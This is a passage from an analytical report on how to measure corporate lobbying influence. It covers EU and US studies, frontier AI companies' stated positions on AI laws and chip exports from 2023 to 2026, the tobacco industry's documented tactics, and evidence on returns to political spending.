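Over all the issues, 39% of business groups gained by more than five points and 44% lost by more than five. Among citizen groups, 65% gained and 12% lost. The typical business group was nevertheless closer to the final law than the typical citizen group was. Using the median positions in the study:

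| | Position | Distance from the outcome, at 50 | Gain compared with no law, at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Citizen groups | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Business did better on distance, and citizen groups did much better on gain, so any claim that either side "won" depends on which measure the writer uses.

The result also does not show that citizen groups had more influence. The Commission mostly proposed new regulation, which citizen groups tended to want and businesses to oppose. Dür and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining between EU institutions could have produced the same laws without any lobbying.

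Business did better on issues where interest groups broadly agreed, with an average score of 9.6, than on issues where they were further apart, where it averaged −8.7. Its average was 23.6 where the European Parliament could not act as a full co-legislator. These patterns fit Culpepper's argument that business does best on quiet issues.

### Matching companies' texts with legislators' words

Placing every group on a scale by hand is slow, so some researchers compare documents with software. For *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) collected nearly 49,000 position papers from more than 2,500 interest groups, and about 51,000 speeches from the 2014–2019 parliament. They used a language model to summarise each text in a few sentences. They then turned the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and looked for close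 matches between position papers and speeches.

Two texts can use similar wording and still disagree. One speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, an EU–US agreement on data transfers, closely resembled a position paper against it. The researchers therefore added a model that checks whether one text contradicts the other.

To test the method, they checked whether it gave high scores to pairs of legislators and groups that had retweeted each other or later met. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.77, which means it scored a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair 77% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) define AUC the same way in *Which bills are lobbied?*.

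Very active legislators and groups explain much of the AUC of 0.77. A crude method that only multiplied the number of documents from each side reached 0.72 on the test using meetings.

Most pairs of a legislator and a group also have no retweet link, which produces many false alarms. At the chosen cut-off, the method flagged 32.5% of the pairs with a link and 5% of those without one. The 666 legislators and 1,676 groups with known Twitter accounts form about 1.1 million pairs, of which 8,754 had a link. If the same rates apply to all these pairs, the method would flag about 2,800 with a link and 55,000 without one, so only about one flagged pair in 20 would have a link. Many of the flagged pairs without a link may still agree on policy, but a researcher would have to read the texts to find out.

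Suresh and colleagues say that a link shows similar views but does not prove influence. They also left out individual companies, which rarely published position papers. The lack of position papers is less of a problem when studying frontier AI companies, which now publish detailed proposals for laws.

Slobozhan and colleagues trained software to predict from a US bill's text whether anyone had lobbied on it. The AUC was about 0.86, and 0.95 when they compared bills that lobbyists had reported at least 50 times with bills nobody had reported. But the software may have partly learned to recognise a bill's subject. In their data, 6,943 health bills attracted lobbying and 3,364 did not, while 414 commemorative bills, such as those naming a day after someone, attracted lobbying and 3,934 did not. Software could do quite well by distinguishing health bills from commemorative ones, without detecting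 anything that lobbyists had changed.

To find evidence of influence, researchers need to compare a company's proposal with the versions of the bill that came before and after it. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) developed a tool that could help, described in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*. They had people rate 4,721 pairs of passages from US bills on a five-point scale from unrelated to identical, then trained models to recognise shared ideas even when the wording differed. The tool compares bills only with other bills, so researchers would first need to test it on company proposals. They would also need to check its results by hand, because changing one word, such as "tax credit" to "tax exemption", can change what a law does.

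### Do agencies act on companies' comments?

Researchers can compare the requests in public comments on proposed US rules with the final rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses' comments influenced the final rules but other groups' comments did not. Businesses' influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

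*Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court, where a judge may ask whether the agency considered the objections.

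These findings are compatible, because agencies can discuss many business comments without acting on them and still change rules more often for businesses than for anyone else. But Love's result shows that citations are a poor measure of influence. It also weakens one inference from *Hall of Mirrors*, which found that agencies cited companies more often when nonprofits funded by those companies had also commented.

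Success rates also depend on the kind of change requested. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. A company that asked for ten clarifications and one exemption could therefore have a high success rate without getting the exemption, even if that was the only request it cared about.

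Companies get another chance to influence a rule when the White House budget office reviews it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This suggests business influence but doesn't prove it, because businesses may have lobbied alone mainly on technical rules that needed correcting anyway.

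For AI, Tran and colleagues used their collection of 2,664 comments to examine what evidence agencies received. One fear is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with more technical material than anyone else can supply or check. The comments show little sign of it. Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

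Businesses mostly cited websites, while trade associations cited more laws and government documents. A company may therefore leave the legal argument to its association, in which case counting only the company's own comment would understate the evidence offered on its behalf.

The business category includes far more than frontier AI companies. Citations also don't measure all technical information, because a company can describe its own unreleased model without citing anything, or explain it to officials in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed policy, since many of the consultations have not led to a rule.

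### Twelve decisions, 2023 to 2026

The table records a win when a company got what it asked for, a loss when the result went against it, and a split when it got part. It counts only positions that a company or its leader stated, or that press reports attributed to the company by name. Evidence of influence is:

- **weak** if the result matches a request but little else connects them
- **moderate** if a request or meeting came before a specific change that matches it, but other explanations remain likely
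- **strong** if the person who made the change credited the company

| Decision | Positions | Result | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, 2023–2024 | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft: don't treat these models as high-risk by default | Split for all three: no high-risk label, but separate duties | Moderate |
| EU timetable, 2025 | Meta: sympathetic to calls for a pause | Split: the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but general-purpose rules began on time | Weak |
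| California SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta: against. xAI's Elon Musk: for. Anthropic: amend it, then cautiously for | Governor vetoed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta: win. xAI: loss. Anthropic: split | Strong for the amendments, weak for the veto |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic: for. OpenAI: accept compliance with federal or EU schemes | Became law. Anthropic: win. OpenAI: split | Weak |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI: for, once the governor had agreed changes | Became law in weaker form. Win for both | Weak |
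| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic: for | Became law. Win | Weak |
| Senate vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Anthropic: against. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon: override state laws | Senate removed the ban. Anthropic: win. Others: loss | Weak |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | As above, with Nvidia also opposed to state-by-state rules | Split for all seven: the order directs lawsuits, but the state laws remain | Weak |
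| Repeal of the "AI diffusion" export rule, May 2025 | Nvidia: repeal it. Microsoft: loosen it. Anthropic: keep and tighten it | Government dropped the rule. Nvidia, Microsoft: win. Anthropic: loss | Weak |
| Sales of advanced chips to China, July and December 2025 | Nvidia: for. Anthropic: against | President allowed them. Nvidia: win. Anthropic: loss | Moderate |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Nvidia: against. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon: for | Congress left it out of the defence bill. Nvidia: win. Others: loss | Weak |
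| Ballot measures on data centres, November 2026 | No single company position covers them | Voters sided against data centres in nearly every one | None |

None of these cases meets Carpenter's standard of proof for capture.

### Europe's general-purpose rules

In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME published the next year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. Google and Microsoft similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever used a model for something risky. The final AI Act did not label general-purpose models as high-risk.

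After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added separate duties to the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable models. France and Germany pushed for lighter rules, partly to protect their own AI companies, so the US companies' influence doesn't fully explain the parts of the law they liked.

### California, New York and Illinois

The only strong evidence of influence comes from SB 1047, a bill that failed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue a developer over weak safety practices before any harm occurred. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made several of the changes and publicly credited Anthropic. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so a table of final laws would not show Anthropic's influence on its text.

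OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted Newsom to veto the bill, but so did several Democratic members of Congress and some prominent academics. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how risky their use was. The public record doesn't show whether his stated reasons were sincere or whether the companies helped persuade him.

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three experts for advice on regulating AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that request, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, includes all three.

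Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, and the endorsement may have affected the legislature's vote. But the report by the experts Newsom convened explains the law's contents at least as well as Anthropic's support does. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law granted only part of this request, by letting the state accept some federal incident reports in place of state ones.

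Giving each law a single score can mislead. On New York's RAISE Act, for example, industry groups gained a great deal on penalties but little on reporting. The version the legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine to $1 million and removed the ban. Developers must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

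OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it, so the table lists it as a win for both. But support that late is weak evidence of what they wanted in the spring, and it doesn't show which company, if any, persuaded her to change the bill.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 315. OpenAI had backed a separate bill to limit developers' liability, but that isn't the same as opposing audits, so the table lists no result for OpenAI on SB 315.

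### Blocking state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for a federal approach that would override state laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt.

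The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Anthropic had opposed it, but so had Republican governors, dozens of state attorneys general and child safety groups. With 99 votes against the ban, Anthropic's opposition was almost certainly unnecessary. The vote is better evidence about the other five companies, because the ban failed despite any access their spending had bought.

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws tried again to get it through Congress in late 2025 and failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. The companies got federal action against state laws, but the order could not repeal those laws.

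### Chips

Export controls divided the companies most clearly. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited chip exports to most countries. Nvidia wanted the rule withdrawn, Microsoft wanted looser limits for countries such as India and Switzerland, and Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and close gaps in it. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A new administration often reverses its predecessor's late rules, so Nvidia may have needed little influence to get the outcome it wanted.

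The evidence is better for chip sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July 2025, and within days the company said the government would let it resume sales of its H20 chip. The two met again in early December, five days before Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. The timing is consistent with Huang influencing the decisions through personal access, which Nvidia's lobbying reports would not show. But the United States was also negotiating with China over rare-earth minerals, and the commerce secretary linked the July decision to those talks.

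The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon did so in private, according to The Wall Street Journal. Both are among Nvidia's largest customers and would have had priority over Chinese buyers. Nvidia spends less on lobbying than either company, but it prevailed when Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill.

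### Data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

Many companies build and own data centres, so these results are weak evidence of any one AI developer's influence. They fit the idea that business loses when many voters are paying attention. They also suggest, like the super PACs' poor results in close races, that money and access help less when the public decides directly.

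### The count, and how easily it changes

The first 11 decisions produce 36 results:

| Company | Wins | Splits | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nvidia | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 11 |

Wins and losses are evenly balanced partly because companies wanted opposite things in six of the decisions, where a win for one usually meant a loss for another. The totals therefore don't measure how much power the industry has when companies agree.

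Anthropic won four times and split twice on AI laws, but lost all three decisions on chips. If the three chip decisions counted as one, because they concern the same dispute, Anthropic's losses and Nvidia's wins would each fall from three to one. Excluding chips would leave Anthropic with no losses. Counting each ballot measure as a separate loss for the industry would add up to 40 losses and outweigh everything else in the table.

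Every result also has the same weight, although a company may care far more about one than another. Dür notes that a group that succeeds on 20% of issues is quite influential if those are the only ones that matter to it.

The 12 decisions are also among the best known in AI policy. Bommasani and colleagues note that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Most bills die without much attention, so companies that oppose regulation would probably do much better in a random sample of bills. The table also leaves out technical standards, where companies may win or lose on a single word without the press noticing.

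Researchers could get a fairer list by setting a selection rule in advance. For one large US study, researchers collected 98 issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. For AI, drawing bills at random from the companies' own lobbying reports would be easier. Researchers would then have to find the companies' positions elsewhere and record how many remained unknown. The sample would still cover only matters the companies chose to lobby on.

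### Rules that nobody proposed

Such lists leave out any rule that officials dropped before proposing it. Dür points out that databases of EU proposals omit ideas that lobbying stopped before the Commission acted, which makes interest groups look less influential than they are. Officials may also drop an idea without being lobbied. For example, when the Commission considers changes to farm subsidies, it is likely to anticipate how farmers' groups will react and avoid changes they would fight.

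The missing cases could change the count a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unions, consumer groups and safety groups ask for 40 AI rules in a year. Legislators introduce ten of them and pass five. Companies that opposed all 40 would have a success rate of 50% among the bills introduced, but 87.5% among everything requested:

35 ÷ 40 = 87.5%

Neither figure measures influence, because some of the 30 missing rules may have been bad ideas, too expensive or beyond the legislature's powers, and would have failed even if no one had opposed them.

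To study the missing rules, a researcher could record at the start of each year what outside groups are asking for, before anyone knows which requests will succeed. They could then follow each request through consultation papers, early drafts and bills, noting where it disappeared and what reason officials gave. They could also compare states. If legislators in several states introduced a rule but those in a state where AI companies employ many people never did, that would be a reason to request emails and meeting records from that state's officials.

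## What did the tobacco industry's record show, and when?

Lawsuits forced US cigarette companies to release a large archive of internal documents, so outsiders know more about the tobacco industry's political methods than about any other industry's. Comparing the archive with the public record of the time shows which parts of a political campaign outsiders can follow as they happen. Outsiders could see donations and new laws, but mostly could not see why the companies funded research or which apparently independent people and groups the companies paid.

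### From 1954 to the 1998 settlement

In 1954, four years after a leading medical journal confirmed a link between smoking and lung cancer, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it, because the money could strengthen the scientists who doubted the link. Outsiders could see that the committee existed but not that it had this purpose.

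By the 1970s the industry was also secretly paying social scientists to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking and cast doubt on its social costs, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association published reports on tobacco advertising bans under the name of J. J. Boddewyn. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* uses internal documents to trace the company's undisclosed part in them. Boddewyn admitted in 1989 that he had been a paid expert witness for the industry, so by then a careful reader could have known about his tie to the industry, though not about the ghost-writing.

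The tobacco industry sometimes hid the purpose of methods that were publicly visible. British tobacco companies, for example, agreed to voluntary limits on marketing and to warnings on packs. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document which shows that companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies promoted the agreements to prevent binding rules and to gain credibility with governments.

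The US Environmental Protection Agency published its assessment of second-hand smoke in December 1992. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris had delayed the assessment by two and a half years with a strategy it called "sand in the gears", which Congressman Thomas Bliley helped carry out.

The industry also sought state laws that barred towns and counties from passing stricter smoking rules, a method known as preemption. More than 31 states had some form of preemption at its peak in the 1990s, and 23 still did in 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*.

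| Method | What outsiders could see at the time | What documents later added |
|---|---|---|
| Research bodies, from 1954 | The organisations and their published work | The aim of creating doubt |
| Paid academics and ghost-written reports, 1970s and 1980s | The publications | Who paid for or wrote them |
| Front groups | Their public campaigns | Which ones the industry was behind |
| Voluntary agreements | The terms | That companies expected them to fail |
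| Donations | Amounts and recipients, where states or Congress required disclosure | What the companies hoped to gain |
| State lobbying and preemption | Registered lobbyists and the laws themselves | National coordination by the companies and their trade association, the Tobacco Institute |

The first research based on the industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, about four decades after the research committee began. A 1998 settlement of lawsuits brought by US states required the companies to release many more documents. In 2006 a federal court drew on the documents in finding that Altria, R.J. Reynolds and other companies had broken US racketeering law. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, count 145 separate acts of racketeering in the ruling.

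Internal documents are excellent evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of effect, because they record how events looked from inside the companies. *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations* used them to study the defeat of President Clinton's 1994 health plan, which a higher tobacco tax would have partly funded. The industry first opposed any increase, but by that summer it had accepted a compromise of 45 cents a pack, phased in over five years. The plan still failed, and the documents point to many reasons for its defeat.

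### Did donations change votes?

Donations were the easiest method of influence to track. In Ohio, the industry's donations to candidates and parties rose from $3,970 in the 1981–82 election cycle to $55,440 in 1995–96, according to *Tobacco Industry Political Activity and Tobacco Control Policy Making in Ohio*.

Advocates compared such gifts with votes during the fight over a national tobacco bill. In 1998 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids scored senators on eight votes. CancerNetwork's *Tobacco contributions are linked votes against tobacco bill* reports that the 43 senators with the lowest scores had received an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, while the 50 with the highest had received an average of $8,108. This comparison ignores party and home state. A Republican from a tobacco-growing state might have opposed the bill without any donations, and the industry would have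 had good reason to help re-elect him.

In *Where there's smoke there's money*, Luke and Krauss (2004) studied how 527 members of Congress voted on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000. The members had received $6.8 million from 17 tobacco company PACs since 1993, an average of about $13,000 each. After adjusting for party, state and the amount of tobacco farming in the state, they found that each extra $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% higher likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote among Democrats and 3.5% among Republicans.

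Party mattered far more than money. Democrats voted with the industry 23% of the time and Republicans 73%. If the 9.8% increase per $10,000 is relative, $10,000 would move a typical Democrat from 23% to about 25%. If it is in percentage points, the same amount would move that Democrat to only 33%.

The study also can't show whether the donations or the votes came first. It adds up donations from 1993 to 2000, so some of the money arrived after the votes it is supposed to explain. The same pattern would appear if companies rewarded members who had already voted in their favor.

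In *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, Monardi and Glantz (1998) tried to separate the effect of donations on state legislators' positions from the effect of positions on donations. They estimated two equations together, one for each direction. Both links held after adjusting for party, majority status and leadership posts. In California, the link between money and positions also held after adjusting for voters' attitudes and legislators' personal characteristics.

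Monardi and Glantz conclude that the money influenced legislators. Their method works only if some factor in the model affects donations without otherwise affecting a legislator's views, and such factors are hard to find. Another weakness is that the measure of legislators' positions came from a survey of people who worked on tobacco issues in each state. They may have given lower scores to legislators they knew had taken tobacco money.

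Together, the studies make it likely that money and votes were connected in a way that party loyalty doesn't fully explain. They don't establish how many votes the money changed, or whether it changed the outcome of any bill.

### The sources that opponents cited

In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked for comments, including on limits to flavours. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich et al., 2017) examined the sources in key comments from both sides. Opponents of regulation relied more often on work that had not been peer reviewed and on work affected by conflicts of interest.

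This finding is about the quality of the evidence, not its influence. An agency can recognise a weak source and ignore it, and a study with a conflict of interest can still be right.

The test would also need changes for AI. In Tran and colleagues' collection of comments on AI, commenters cited peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which researchers post before review, in almost equal numbers. Commenters of every type cited both. Much serious AI research first appears as preprints, so a lack of peer review is weak evidence of who is behind it. Funding and authorship are better markers. Tran and colleagues found that all types of commenter cited their own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

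### Article 5.3 and the Interference Index

Governments eventually wrote the lessons of the documents into international law. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to deal with the industry openly, and only when strictly necessary to regulate it.

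The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index scores countries against those guidelines and is the nearest existing model for scoring an industry's influence country by country. Civil society groups answer 20 questions about their own government, most on a scale up to 5, where higher is worse. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) gives the results. The table compares two countries.

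| Group of questions | Maximum | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry participation in making policy | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Industry charity, and benefits such as delayed laws | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Unnecessary contact | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Lack of transparency | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Conflicts of interest | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Lack of preventive measures | 25 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 89 of 95, or 94% |

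The United States has not joined the treaty, so a question about delegations to treaty meetings doesn't apply to it. Its published score of 94 appears to be scaled up from 95 possible points.

The 2025 edition covers 100 countries, with scores ranging from 14 for Brunei to 98 for the Dominican Republic. Of the 90 countries that had taken part before, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same.

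A quarter of the points in these totals are for missing safeguards, such as a code of conduct for officials, so a country can score badly without anyone having influenced a decision. Other points depend on policy itself. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of its smokefree generation laws among the main reasons. If a repeal raises the interference score, the score is not independent evidence that interference caused the repeal.

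Scores also depend on how hard the researchers look. For Britain's 2023 report, Gatehouse, Silver and colleagues drew on 973 freedom of information requests, a method that earlier editions had not used systematically. Their paper, *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2023* (2025), partly attributes Britain's fall from 3rd place to 21st to the additional incidents they found. Secrecy can also lower a country's score. Assunta and Dorotheo, who created the index, warn in *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2015) that a low score may only mean that nobody could find public evidence. They add that a score twice as high does not mean twice as much interference, and that they could not agree on how to weight the questions. The people scoring the countries are not neutral, because they also campaign for tobacco control.

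*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the interference scores are related to policy. Across 30 countries, each additional 10 points on the 2019 index was associated with tobacco control about 0.9 points weaker on a scale from 6 to 29. A supplementary analysis of 72 countries found almost the same slope. But the scores were not linked to tobacco taxes, which the World Health Organization considers the most effective measure. When the results were broken down by type of question and type of policy, only 2 of 56 comparisons were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance.

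The incidents behind the scores are often better evidence than the scores. In Slovenia, the anti-corruption commission released documents showing that members of parliament had copied lobbyists' text into the explanatory notes of a bill to delay plain cigarette packs. In Malaysia, the deputy health minister told parliament that industry lobbying had removed a ban on sales to anyone born in 2007 or later.

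### How far the comparison with AI holds

Cigarettes have no safe level of use, so it was easy to judge whether a policy that protected sales harmed the public. AI systems have wide benefits as well as risks, and a rule that slows their use could also do harm. Evidence that an AI company influenced a law is therefore much weaker evidence of capture than similar evidence about a tobacco company.

Tobacco companies also largely shared one position, so Luke and Krauss could classify votes as for or against the industry. AI companies often take opposite sides, as they did on state AI laws in 2025, so a study of donations and votes would need to score votes separately for each company.

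The treaty's limits on contact between government and industry would work badly for AI. Birhane and colleagues draw on tobacco and other industries to call for binding rules on dealings between government and AI companies. Rules on disclosure would be useful, but the tobacco index also penalises governments for accepting the industry's help to carry out policy. By that standard, a government that tested unreleased models with their developers' cooperation would score worse than one that never tested them.

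*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* points out that preemption is not harmful in itself, since a higher level of government may use it to guarantee minimum protections. For AI, researchers should record whether a federal law lets states adopt stronger protections than its own.

Other lessons about measurement don't depend on how harmful the product is. The most important is to count third parties. In Britain's later dispute over plain packs, 82 organisations with financial ties to tobacco companies carried out 60% of all the opposition's activities, according to *Standardised tobacco packaging*. The companies themselves carried out 28%. Anyone tracking only the companies would have missed about two-thirds of the activity linked to them:

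60 ÷ (60 + 28) = 68%

Companies did 64% of the direct lobbying, but third parties produced 88% of the research and 78% of the public communications, and rarely disclosed their ties to the companies. A lobbying register would have captured little of the campaign beyond what the companies ran themselves. Grants from AI companies to think tanks and academics are therefore worth tracking even when the sums are small.

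The record should also include delays. The second-hand smoke assessment eventually came out, so a list of final decisions would count it as a defeat for the industry and omit the two and a half years the industry gained. For voluntary commitments, the record should show whether companies changed their behavior.

In 1980, a researcher looking for documentary evidence of the tobacco industry's intent would have found very little, although the companies' files already contained it. The tobacco case does not show what AI companies' files contain. But until a court case or a leak makes those files public, the lack of documentary evidence is a poor reason to conclude that an AI company had no such intent.

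## Does political spending change policy? Evidence from finance and other industries

Political spending usually has very little effect on the chance that a particular law passes, according to the more careful studies of US industries. It can still be profitable, because a law may be worth thousands of times what a company spends trying to influence it. Money may have mattered more in banking before and after the 2008 crisis, though regulators and bankers may simply have made the same mistakes.

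### Why companies don't spend more

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics if money could buy policy. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found the same gap three decades later. In 2000, defence companies and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, and the government signed about $134 billion of defence contracts.

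One estimate implies that $192,000 in donations saved the sugar subsidy in a 1985 House vote. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to producers over five years. If returns were that high, other industries would donate much more than they do. Among the 500 largest US companies, 40% had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC donations to congressional candidates were close to the legal limit of $10,000.

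Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most political donations are more like charitable gifts than investments. People give because they care about the result or because a friend asked. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in amounts averaging $115. Candidates who can raise money this way have little need to sell their votes to companies.

Tullock's question has other answers. One is that companies spend more on lobbying than on donations. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) estimated that interest groups spent about $2 billion a year on federal lobbying and donated about $500 million per election cycle. Another answer is that a company also benefits from laws its rivals paid to promote, so each company has a reason to spend less.

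Part of the 2003 explanation is weaker today. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, independent groups have been free to spend unlimited sums on elections. Marc Andreessen's $25 million gift to Leading the Future equals the donations of about 217,000 people giving $115 each, so candidates can't easily replace such money with small gifts. But rich donors may also give out of conviction, so a large gift doesn't show that the donor expects a profit.

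### Donations and votes in Congress

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and congressional votes. In about three-quarters of the estimates, donations had no statistically significant effect, or larger donations were associated with less support.

They then ran their own test on House members from 1978 to 1994, using ratings by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Each rating, from 0 to 100, measures how often a member voted with the Chamber. The table shows how much a rating changed with extra PAC donations, depending on what the analysis adjusted for.

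| Adjusted for | $60,000 more from companies | $50,000 more from unions |
|---|---|---|
| Party and how the district votes | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Party and all lasting differences between districts | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| All lasting differences between legislators | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The estimates in the last row compare each legislator with themselves across years, and they are too small to distinguish from zero. Companies evidently gave to members who already agreed with them. A change in a member's party, by contrast, moved the rating by more than 30 points. Luke and Krauss's tobacco study adjusted for party and state but did not compare members with themselves across years, so it may have overstated the effect of donations.

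However, votes are only part of a legislator's work. A donor might get a clause removed in committee, and the final vote would not show that influence.

### What a dollar of lobbying returns

Tax laws suit this research because the benefit comes in dollars. In 2004 the American Jobs Creation Act let US companies bring foreign profits home at a steep one-time discount, which cut the top tax rate on them from 35% to 5.25%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, compared the savings of 93 companies that had lobbied for the discount with what they spent on lobbying:

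$62.5 billion ÷ $282.7 million = 221

This is the source of the widely quoted claim that lobbying returns 22,000%. That figure counts the whole saving as a result of the lobbying, which is right only if the law had no chance without it. It also covers only a successful campaign. Suppose a company spends $1 lobbying for a law worth $221 to it. The company breaks even on average if lobbying raises the law's chance of passing by 1 ÷ 221, or 0.45 percentage points. So a successful campaign can have a huge payoff even if lobbying has very little effect on Congress.

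Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, explain that circumstances also helped, because Congress was repealing an export subsidy that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal, which freed about $50 billion for other tax breaks. They looked for something that would affect how much a company lobbied but not how much profit it brought home. They chose the politics of the company's closest ally in Congress, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut. Using this method, which they designed to give an upper limit, they found that an extra $1 of lobbying was associated with about $32 in tax savings, a seventh of the earlier figure.

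Even the $32 estimate may be too high. Every company got the same discount, so a company's extra lobbying could increase its own savings only by making the law more likely or more generous for everyone. Companies with the most money abroad also had the most reason to lobby. The method corrects for this only if an ally's politics were unrelated to the size of a company's foreign profits.

Broader tax studies also find that companies benefit from political spending. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, found that among all US companies with public accounts, those that spent 1% more on lobbying had tax rates 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. This relationship can't hold for large increases, because doubling the spending would then cut the rate by at least 50 points, and the top federal rate was 35%. Chirinko and Wilson, in *Can Lower Tax Rates Be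 Bought?*, studied 48 states and estimated that $1 of business campaign donations was worth about $6.65 in lower state corporate taxes.

### Small effects and good returns

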